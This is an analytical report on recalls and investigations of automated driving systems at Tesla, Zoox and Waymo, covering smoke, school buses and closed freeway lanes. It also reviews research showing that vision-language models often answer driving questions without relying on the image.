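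In another request, which could do more to settle the dispute, NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The request covers each sensor arrangement since 2020, including those with radar. Laboratory tests on artificially corrupted images can show how much worse a model performs in fog, but these measurements would come from Tesla's own hardware.

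### A robotaxi with several sensors in heavy smoke

Extra sensors don't guarantee that a car will recognise conditions it can't handle. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, equips its driverless cars with cameras, radar and lidar. In July 2026 it recalled the software in all 105 of them because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an incident on June 20 in which an empty Zoox car entered a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no other event like it.

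Several types of sensor were evidently not enough to keep the car out of the fire scene. The reason is unclear, because Zoox left the section of the report on the cause blank. The smoke may have degraded the sensors, or the sensors may have worked well enough while the software failed to treat smoke as a reason to stay away. Radar that works well through smoke will help a car avoid a fire engine, but it won't necessarily help the car recognise that the road ahead is a fire scene.

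To fix the problem, Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released a software update on July 15. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* describes the update as adding smoke detection, whereas Zoox writes that it improved an ability the cars already had. If Zoox is right, its cars had some smoke detection on June 20, but it was not good enough.

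This suggests that cars with more sensors still need to detect degradation. It is weak evidence for relying on cameras alone, since the Zoox car stopped without injuring anyone and nobody knows what a camera-only car would have done in the same smoke. The Zoox car also had no driver to warn, so its software had to recognise the danger and respond without help. A week before the recall became public, NHTSA's head warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

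### What nine crashes can show

Nine crashes are enough to show that FSD has repeatedly failed in this way and that ordinary conditions can cause the failure. Investigators can also reconstruct the crashes, including what the cameras recorded and when the alert came. A regulator or manufacturer can act on evidence like this without knowing the crash rate. Zoox, for example, recalled its whole fleet after one incident in which no one was injured.

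The nine crashes don't establish whether FSD is more dangerous in poor visibility than a human driver or a similar system with radar. That comparison requires the number of miles FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust, and the crash rate of human drivers or the radar system in the same conditions. Nine crashes would mean one every 3.3 million miles if Teslas had driven 30 million such miles on FSD, but one every 33 million if they had driven 300 million. Nobody has published the actual mileage in these conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage on FSD, but only since July 2024 and without a breakdown by visibility, so even a complete answer would not provide that figure.

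The count of nine is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. If all six of the newer incidents turn out to be related, the total will rise to 15. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in its earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance system. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. That investigation was much broader, so the difference in crash counts is weak evidence of which system is safer.

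NHTSA started from crashes, which creates a selection effect because a timely alert that prevents a crash leaves no crash to report. If FSD had warned drivers in time on 10,000 other occasions, NHTSA would still have the same nine crashes. The sensitivity of Tesla's degradation detection therefore can't be estimated from these crashes alone, which is why the agency's request for counts of correct alarms and missed cases is important.

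Outsiders have less information than NHTSA because Tesla redacts the narrative and software version in 99.9% of its crash reports, according to Electrek. Without the version, a reader can't tell whether a car had the updated degradation detection. Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal crashes in the federal records in which Autopilot or FSD was engaged, but so much is missing that it is hard to know whether the cameras were impaired in any of them. Tesla publishes its own safety statistics, but Senator Markey's office (2026) called them misleading and incomplete in a letter to NHTSA.

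## Waymo robotaxis at stopped school buses and in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs several thousand driverless taxis in American cities. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, and they operate at Level 4, so nobody on board is expected to correct a mistake. Since September 2025 they have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children, and in 2026 they drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo has not attributed these incidents to glare, fog or dust. In many of the school bus cases, the car stopped for the bus and then drove past it.

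### From the Atlanta video to the recall

A stopped American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its left side. Some buses also have a crossing arm at the front, which makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for its driver to see them. Texas law requires drivers who approach a bus showing these signals to stop and remain stopped.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta pulled out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove off along its left side, passing the crossing arm near children who were getting off and then the extended stop arm. A local television station aired a video, as Michigan Public (2025) reported, and on October 17 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation,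 PE25013. The agency had only this incident on file, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been others.

By November 20, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations in which Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses, an average of 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But Waymo did not finish installing them until November 17, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

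The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo owned and had already updated. The company knew of 12 citations related to the problem and no collisions.

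### Why the cars set off again

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to get out of the way.

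The cars had this feature before they began to set off early, which happened only after a software release dated August 20, 2025. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September.

A simplified example shows how a new prediction method can expose a bad driving rule. Suppose the planning software assigns a penalty of 10 for blocking a bus that is trying to move and 5 for driving past a bus with its signals on, then picks the option with the lower expected penalty. If it estimates a 5% chance that the car is blocking the bus, the expected penalty is 0.5 for staying and 5 for leaving, so the car stays. If a new release raises that estimate to 60%, the expected penalty for staying rises to 6 and the car leaves. The penalties were wrong from the start, but they didn't make the car pass the bus while the estimate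 was low. Waymo has not published its method, which is certainly more complicated.

After Waymo's fix, getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. In the example, raising the second penalty to 1,000 would keep the car stopped regardless of the estimate. Changing the priorities is more robust than correcting only the prediction, because a later release could make the prediction wrong again.

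On Waymo's account, the defect was mostly in the driving rules, because the cars detected the buses well enough to stop for them. But the software also misjudged what a bus was about to do when its lights were flashing and its stop arm was out, which a human driver would take to mean that the bus was staying where it was. NHTSA is also looking into whether the cars reliably recognise these signals. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses and when it allows a car to pass one.

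Waymo pointed out that the sensors and software that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses. This reduces the risk, since the car could still brake for a child it detected. But a bus can hide a child from cameras and lidar just as it can from a driver, and if the child steps out from in front of the bus, the car may not have time to stop.

### The recall query

The violations continued after the fix. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, even though Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December. The last five occurred over about eight weeks, compared with 1.5 a week during the autumn. The numbers are small and those eight weeks included the winter holiday, but the decline is consistent with the fix having partly worked.

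On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The agency opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations in addition to those in Austin. NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

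Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026). This is encouraging if true, but citations are an incomplete measure of violations because someone has to record each violation and then act on it. In the first case that Waymo traced to the defect, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, and nobody issued a citation. Most schools also close for the summer, so few school buses were running in several of the months since March.

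NHTSA's finding is also weaker evidence against the fix than it may seem, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If there were 9 incidents in those nine weeks and 19 in the next 38 weeks of school, 68% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had halved. Still, a recall is meant to remove a defect, so a fix that only halved the rate could well be inadequate.

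As with Tesla's crashes, calculating a failure rate also requires a measure of exposure, in this case how often Waymo's cars encounter a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for that number for each vehicle.

### A question for a person in Michigan

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the post-fix violations, which involved a person as well as software.

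At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car was driving east on an undivided street in Austin. The school district had wanted Waymo's cars off the road at that hour. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, this time in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo car. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

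The November fix would not necessarily prevent this, because a rule that keeps a car stopped for a bus with active signals works only if the software has correctly determined that the signals are active. The agent's wrong answer seems to have led the software to treat them as inactive, so the rule did not keep the car stopped.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". The picture may have been poor, or the agent may have looked at it only briefly. A strobing light is dark between flashes, so a single frame might show it as off, although that would not explain why the agent missed two stop arms. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and assumed that they had no reason to stop. The prompt may have been confusing too, because it combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on.

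Remote assistance is most useful when a person can easily resolve what the software can't, as in SAE International's example of the empty bag in the road. But agents who answer thousands of prompts will get some wrong. Suppose Waymo's cars send 2,000 prompts a year about school buses whose signals are on. If agents wrongly answer "No" to 1% of them, and the cars always follow the answer, the cars will illegally pass 20 buses a year.

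The company could instead require the car's own software to confirm the agent's answer before the car moves. These cases are hard for the software, so suppose it is wrong in one out of five, independently of the agent. The cars would then illegally pass 4 buses instead of 20, and they would wait needlessly in about 1,600 of the 8,000 cases in which the signals were off. That seems acceptable if the waits are short, but a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance.

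The benefit would probably be smaller in practice because the agent and the software use the same cameras, so an awkward angle or a dirty lens could mislead both. The software has the advantage that it can recheck the stop arms just before the car moves, whereas the agent's answer describes the scene when the agent looked.

The Waymo car was already stopped, and staying stopped was safe and legal. If the design treats "No" as permission to leave, one mistaken click can undo a correct decision. In radiology, the usual worry is the reverse, that a machine's wrong suggestion will override a doctor's correct judgement.

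Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. The comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis make roads safer overall, and Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. It is less relevant to whether the software has a defect. One driver ignoring a stop arm in Austin is little evidence of how drivers behave in Atlanta, but a flaw in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars at once. Waymo can also correct all of those cars within days.

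### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars began entering stretches of freeway that construction crews had closed. The table lists the incidents in the company's two recalls over this problem.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| May 18 | 7 | Cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
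| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| After a software update on November 6 | 3 | Cars entered lanes closed off with cones |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo first filed this recall in June, after taking its cars off freeways in May. It said the defect occurred because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first cause is a bad driving decision and the second is a failure of perception, but the wording leaves unclear how much each contributed. In Phoenix, at least, Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the signs.

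Bad priorities in the software could send a car through a line of cones, much as they sent cars past school buses. For example, the car may move into a closed lane to avoid a slow truck if the software treats the truck as the more serious hazard. A recall in May had involved a clearer case of detecting a hazard and then acting wrongly. On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

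Waymo tried to address both causes in its June update. It made its cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which is sensible because it reduces the danger to workers even when the car is unsure. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed remote assistance to do more if a car entered a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

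The incidents resumed in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cited Waymo's later recall filing in describing eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 and three more after another update on November 6. Three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These were apparently not the three cars that entered closed lanes after the update, since it came a day later.

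California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. It announced the restriction on November 17, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Besides the Route 101 closure, the DMV pointed to an incident on Highway 280 in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers conducting a traffic break. Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country too. It had been using freeways in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

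On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gave the number of vehicles as 4,488. According to The Machine Record, an online register of such cases, another news report gave it as 3,871, but that is the figure from the June recall and probably a mistake.

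Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Two software updates that year had failed to stop the problem, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed. The DMV's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

### Cones, signs and hand signals

A car can detect every cone on a freeway and still drive into a closed lane. If the software treats cones only as obstacles, it may plan a path between them, because the gaps are often wide enough for a car. To keep the car out of the closed lane, the software has to recognise that the cones together form a boundary, even where a missing cone leaves a wider gap, and work out which side is closed. It also has to give that boundary priority over the painted lane markings and the digital map, both of which may still show an open lane.

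NHTSA's December 2025 letter defines traffic control devices by their purpose of communicating a rule, a warning or guidance to road users, and it includes the signs and signals mounted on school buses. The software therefore has to interpret these devices as well as detect them. With a ramp closure sign, it has to read the words, decide which ramp they refer to and establish whether the closure is in force yet. A school bus's stop arm can be extended or folded in, and it may not apply to oncoming traffic if a barrier or median divides the road.

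A traffic break is harder because the signal is the way a vehicle moves. A patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it. Even if a perception system tracked the patrol car perfectly and predicted its path, the planning software might still treat it as a slow vehicle to overtake.

To obey hand signals, the software has to distinguish a police officer from a pedestrian waving to a friend, work out which vehicles the gesture is meant for, follow it even when the traffic light shows the opposite, and remember the instruction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo's recall on manual traffic control followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Rivers reported that the cars failed to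 stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the reports suggest that the car stopped as directed and then set off when it lost sight of the officer.

If so, the sensors may have worked correctly, since they can't detect an officer behind a truck. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that the order to stop still applied. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo's software may have made a comparable mistake by discarding the order to stop when the officer disappeared from view. Waymo finished installing an update for this problem on November 6.

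The cars could rely less on vision if they received some of this information in another form. Road authorities usually know about construction closures in advance, and a car that has the schedule doesn't need to read the sign on the ramp. Waymo already uses information about planned closures, but schedules change, and crews sometimes start early or finish late. Schedules also can't include a crash that happened five minutes ago, and the only notice of that closure may be an officer standing in the road.

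## Driving questions answered without seeing the road

Waymo's software in Austin sent a question to a person to determine whether a school bus had its signals on. Researchers are exploring whether vision-language models could answer such questions and explain a car's decisions in words. Such an explanation is useful only if it depends on the road ahead, but several studies have found models that give equally plausible answers when the image is blank.

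### DriveBench and the no-image test

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a set of questions they built. They ran the test in 17 settings: clear pictures, 15 kinds of damaged picture, and no picture at all. They used software to add the damage, which includes fog, snow, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur and a dead camera.

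DriveBench contains 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions, but the frames show only 200 moments of driving, taken from an existing dataset called DriveLM. Six cameras filmed each moment, and DriveBench includes 16 versions of each of the resulting 1,200 pictures. Only 1,261 of the questions are original. The rest mention the damage to the pictures or ask about it.

The questions cover four tasks: perception (what objects are around the car and how they are moving), prediction (what will happen next), planning (what the car should do) and behaviour (the car's own steering and speed).

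For the no-image test, the researchers replaced every picture with a black one and left the text unchanged. If a model's accuracy barely changes, the pictures were adding little to its score. The table shows some of the results for multiple-choice perception questions, which ask whether an object is going ahead, turning left or turning right. The figures in brackets give model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

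| Model | Clear picture | Black picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 (4.2) | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7) | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 (4.2) | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The first four models did about as well without a picture, but the other three lost between 20 and 37 points. Part of that drop may come from models correctly declining to answer when shown a black picture, which earns no marks.

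The pictures did contain the answers. People who looked at a sample of the clear ones got 93.3% of these questions right.

### What GPT-4o's 95% measures

An earlier version of the paper by Xie and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, kept about 95% of its performance on open-ended prediction and planning questions when it had no picture. Another model, GPT-3.5, marked each answer out of 100. Without the picture, GPT-4o's mark fell from 51.3 to 49.1 on prediction and from 75.8 to 73.2 on planning. The 95% is the share of its mark that GPT-4o kept, not the share of questions it answered correctly.

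GPT-4o's prediction and planning scores fell unusually little. The larger Qwen2-VL fell from 49 to 6 on prediction but kept most of its planning score.

Planning questions are often easy to answer without seeing the road. Asked which actions could lead to a collision with a particular object, GPT-4o said suddenly speeding up or changing lanes. Those actions could cause a collision with almost any object near a car, and the answer scored 87 out of 100.

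### A model that always answers "going straight"

Datasets of ordinary driving mostly show cars going straight. In DriveLM's test set, the car is going straight in 628 of the 799 answers about its own movement (78.6%). Each answer also gives the car's speed, but these counts cover only steering.

A program that always answers "straight" is right whenever that is the correct answer and wrong the rest of the time. A hypothetical model that uses images of the road gets 75% of the straight cases and 90% of the others right.

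| Correct answer | Cases | Program that always answers "straight" | Model that looks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | 628 | 628 right | 471 right |
| Steering left or right | 171 | 0 right | 154 right |
| Total | 799 | 628 (78.6%) | 625 (78.2%) |

The program scores higher, even though it never identifies a turn. If testers instead average the accuracy for straight driving and the accuracy for steering, the program scores 50% and the model scores 82.5%.

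Training on such data can teach a model to answer without relying on the pictures. Xie and colleagues tested DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on DriveLM. It answered 95.6% of the dataset's perception questions correctly with pictures, and over 90% after the researchers set all of its visual information to zero. On behaviour questions its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.9%, so it was using the pictures for those.

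The researchers made the answers in DriveBench more balanced, but "going ahead" is still correct for half of the multiple-choice perception questions. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer every time, so it scored 50% with and without a picture. GPT-4o scored 59%, only nine points higher.

A model can beat 50% without a picture because the wording contains clues. The questions name the camera and give the object's coordinates, and an object near the middle of the front camera's view is probably a car driving in the same direction. To test this, the researchers removed the coordinates and marked the object with a red box in the picture instead. The smaller Qwen2-VL's score without a picture then dropped from 56.5% to exactly 50%.

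A still picture is poor evidence of movement, so a model could reasonably fall back on what is usual. When the researchers also gave the smaller Qwen2-VL two earlier frames, its accuracy rose to 61% with pictures and fell to 51.5% with black ones, which widened the gap from 2.5 points to 9.5. This suggests that the limits of still pictures partly explain the model's results, but people did far better with the same kind of pictures.

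### Marks for plausible prose

GPT-3.5 marked each open-ended answer by comparing it with a correct written answer. In one example, water on the lens obscured a scene that included a cyclist and a red light. Asked for the important objects, Qwen2-VL listed vehicles, traffic lights and pedestrians "who may cross the road", a reasonable list for almost any street. The answer received 60 out of 100, including 25 for clarity, concision and grammar.

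The marks also depended on the information GPT-3.5 was given. It gave one answer 86 when it had only the marking scheme and the correct answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. Xie and colleagues used detailed marking schemes and descriptions for their main results, yet GPT-4o still kept about 95% of its mark. Better marking evidently helps, but it can't fix a question that has a good generic answer.

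Older automatic scores, which count how many words an answer shares with the correct one, can be even more misleading. DriveLM-Agent came first on one of these by a wide margin, mainly because it had learned how the dataset's answers are phrased.

The no-image test can't catch every fault of this kind, because a model may base its answer on damage to the image rather than on the road. When the researchers added motion blur to one scene, GPT-4o answered that the car was driving fast, and they attributed the answer to the blur. The answer received full marks because the car was driving fast.

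### Asking about the damage

People became noticeably less accurate when the pictures were damaged, whereas most of the models barely changed. This isn't evidence that all of those models are robust, because several did just as well with a black picture, and fog could therefore do little to lower their accuracy.

The models seldom mentioned the damage unless the question did. When the researchers added a phrase such as "in the snowy day" to the question, most models became less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 9 points in fog and 13 in darkness. Some answers now said it was impossible to tell how the object was moving, which counted as wrong but was often the better response.

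Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of the damage all along. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the question mentioned the damage, and that might make a model more cautious even if it detected nothing. Mentioning snow in questions about clear pictures would help show whether the wording alone has this effect.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They asked the models to identify the damage, and LLaVA-1.5's 7-billion-parameter version got the weather right about 70% of the time. The same model answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. It could often detect the weather in the picture, but this didn't affect its other answers.

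Degradation detection in a car therefore requires more than a model that can recognise fog. Another part of the software has to query the model about fog regularly and act on its answers. In the crashes that led to NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, the warning came too late or not at all.

### Repairing the picture

The version of the paper presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in October 2025 adds a remedy called Robust Agentic Utilization. A vision-language model first identifies the kind of damage in the picture. The software then chooses a restoration program trained for that damage, cleans up the picture and passes it to an ordinary object detector. The model only needs to check again when conditions change, which reduces the computing required.

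The researchers tried this with two detectors, BEVFormer and DETR3D, and six kinds of picture damage. They scored each detector out of 100, combining how many objects it found with how accurately it estimated their position, size and speed. On damaged pictures, the remedy raised BEVFormer's average score from 30.6 to 35.4 and DETR3D's from 30.8 to 34.1. These gains of about 16% and 11% recovered only about a quarter of the points lost to the damage.

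Most of the improvement came from snow, as the results for BEVFormer show. It scores 51.7 on clear pictures.

| Damage | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Snow | 16.9 | 41.3 |
| Motion blur | 22.9 | 28.4 |
| Darkness | 25.3 | 29.2 |
| Excess brightness | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| Fog | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Fewer colours | 36.4 | 29.7 |

Without snow, BEVFormer's average gain is less than one point, and DETR3D gets slightly worse. Restoration made pictures with fewer colours harder to use, probably because software can't recover lost colour information. It is promising for snow, at least for snow added by software. Xie and colleagues suggest restoring images before a vision-language model answers a question, but they tested this only on object detection.

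### Yes-bias and the word "not"

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) diagnosed the problem in more detail in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*. They asked six open models, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. The questions concern bad weather and junctions, and many are about what a driver should do, such as whether to turn on the headlights. A program worked out the correct answers from the images' existing labels.

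The researchers also repeated the questions with a blank image. Models didn't respond very consistently, often giving confident driving advice anyway and at other times declining to answer. The main paper describes these results without accuracy figures, so they can't be compared directly with DriveBench's.

The paper measures yes-bias, the tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". On the weather questions, the model Moondream got 76.0% of the "yes" questions and 46.5% of the "no" questions right, a gap of +29.5 points. SmolVLM got 43.8% and 85.8%, a gap of -42.0 points. Moondream's gap was larger on the junction questions, at +39.5 points.

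Overall accuracy does not reveal this bias. SmolVLM and another model, PaliGemma, both answered 66.7% of the weather questions correctly. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", while SmolVLM missed more than half of the "yes" cases. Such a bias is dangerous if a model tends to answer "no" when asked whether to slow down, or "yes" when asked whether it is safe to overtake.

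All six models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones. The researchers suggest that "yes" is more often correct at night, for example for questions about headlights, so a model can do well by expecting that answer. This fits Moondream, which scored 80% at night and 37% on clear days, but not SmolVLM, which also did better at night despite leaning heavily towards "no". The models may instead have done better because darkness is easy to recognise.

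Models had more trouble with negated questions. If the answer to "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" is "yes", the answer to "Should the driver not turn on the headlights?" is "no". A model that ignores the word "not" gives the same answer to both and gets one of them wrong. LLaVA-OneVision got 78% of the original weather questions right, so if it always ignored "not", it would get about 22% of the negated ones right. It got 44%, which suggests it sometimes took the word into account.

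Five of the six models scored between 37% and 52% on negated weather questions, no better than chance. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73%, close to its 76% on the original questions, so even a small model can handle negation. But it scored only 57% on a separate set of questions about the positions and movements of road users. Rewording the weather questions without changing their meaning had much less effect. The models kept the same answer about 79% to 87% of the time.

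### The same street in fog, rain and snow

A working camera rarely produces a blank image, so Gangisetty and colleagues also ran a counterfactual image test. They used software to make a foggy, a rainy and a snowy version of each of 24 clear daytime scenes. The street stays the same, so a change in the answer should be due to the weather.

On average, the models changed their answers in 29% of the pairs. Moondream did so in 13% and PaliGemma in 39%. The researchers regard these rates as low, because bad weather should often change what a driver does.

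The measure is weak because it counts every changed answer, right or wrong. Fog should change the answer to a question about headlights, but usually not to one about whether the junction has a traffic light. Suppose the answer should change in 30 of 100 pairs. A perfect model changes those 30, while a model that changes 30 answers at random includes only about 9 of those, yet both score 30%. Moondream's 13% still looks too low, but PaliGemma's higher rate doesn't show that its changes were correct.

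### Confidence in glare and fog

A car could at least ignore a model's worst answers if the model's confidence fell whenever its picture became unreliable. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence fell this way in five models with up to about 10 billion parameters. They added glare, fog, motion blur and blocked patches of lens to pictures from four sets of driving questions.

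One of the five was NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which is designed for driving. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning it can output a path for the car to follow as well as text. The researchers tested only its answers to questions.

The effect of damaging the pictures depended on the questions. On questions from French driving theory tests, which draw partly on general driving knowledge, most models' accuracy hardly changed. Alpamayo got 45.5% right with clear pictures and 45.0% with glare. On questions that involve counting and locating objects, glare reduced Alpamayo's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.1% and Qwen3.5's from 42.1% to 29.5%. This is evidence that the models use pictures when a question requires it. The DriveBench results may partly reflect questions that didn't depend enough on the pictures.

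Qwen3.5's confidence did not fall with its accuracy in glare. Its expected calibration error on the counting and locating questions rose from 49.5 points with clear pictures to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% with clear pictures and 93% with glare, where fewer than a third of its answers were right.

Alpamayo was much less overconfident, but its uncertainty poorly predicted which answers were wrong. The researchers calculated an uncertainty score for each answer, based partly on how much the image had contributed. On the clear pictures, a randomly chosen correct answer from Alpamayo had a lower score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 52% of the time. If the model abstained when uncertain, it would therefore discard correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

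The researchers also tried a technique that focuses a model on the parts of the picture most relevant to the question. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy by about 8 points on the clear counting and locating questions but lowered it by 4 on questions about distance and direction. On the theory questions, accuracy improved but the model's confidence became less reliable. The technique usually adds less than a second to each answer, but even that delay can matter in a moving car.

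### Labelling pixels and describing scenes

In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) argue against using the quality of a car's ordinary perception software to predict how well a vision-language model will cope. They gave both kinds of system the same blurred, darkened and partly covered street pictures, and found that their performance did not worsen in step. The perception programs labelled every pixel as road, person, car and so on, while the vision-language models described the scene and judged whether it was safe to proceed.

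The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. One model, CLIP, already missed at least one kind of safety-critical object in 94% of the clear pictures, so damaging the pictures could raise that rate only slightly. Another, Qwen2-VL, had a safety error rate of 100% on clear pictures, mostly because only 4% of its answers contained a decision that the scoring program could read. The vision-language models also never received the labelled pixels, so the study doesn't show errors passing from one system to the other.

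Its results for the perception programs are more useful. In the worst darkness, one program's accuracy fell close to zero on several safety-critical kinds of object, although it still labelled most of the road correctly. Averaging its accuracy over all kinds of object would hide part of that failure.

### From answers to driving

These studies mostly test small open models, and GPT-4o is now old. Larger models may well do better, although in DriveBench the larger Qwen2-VL was hardly more accurate than the smaller one when given a clear picture. None of the studies tests a complete driving system on the road. A car that uses a vision-language model may also have a separate detector, radar or lidar, any of which could stop it from acting on an invented answer.

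A model that uses the picture can still make a bad decision. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searched for combinations of conditions, such as bad weather and a nearby pedestrian, in which a model consistently fails. It found that leading models often overlooked major obstructions and recommended actions that would cause crashes in simulation. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the models best at interpreting a scene were not always best at predicting what would happen next.

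In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the link between seeing and deciding by asking models to identify important objects, describe the scene and choose an action. GPT-4.1 identified the most important object in 67% of cases and chose the best action in 57%, but it scored only 46% on special conditions such as roadworks and accidents. Scores for seeing and deciding were only weakly correlated in the two models whose results the paper reports in detail.

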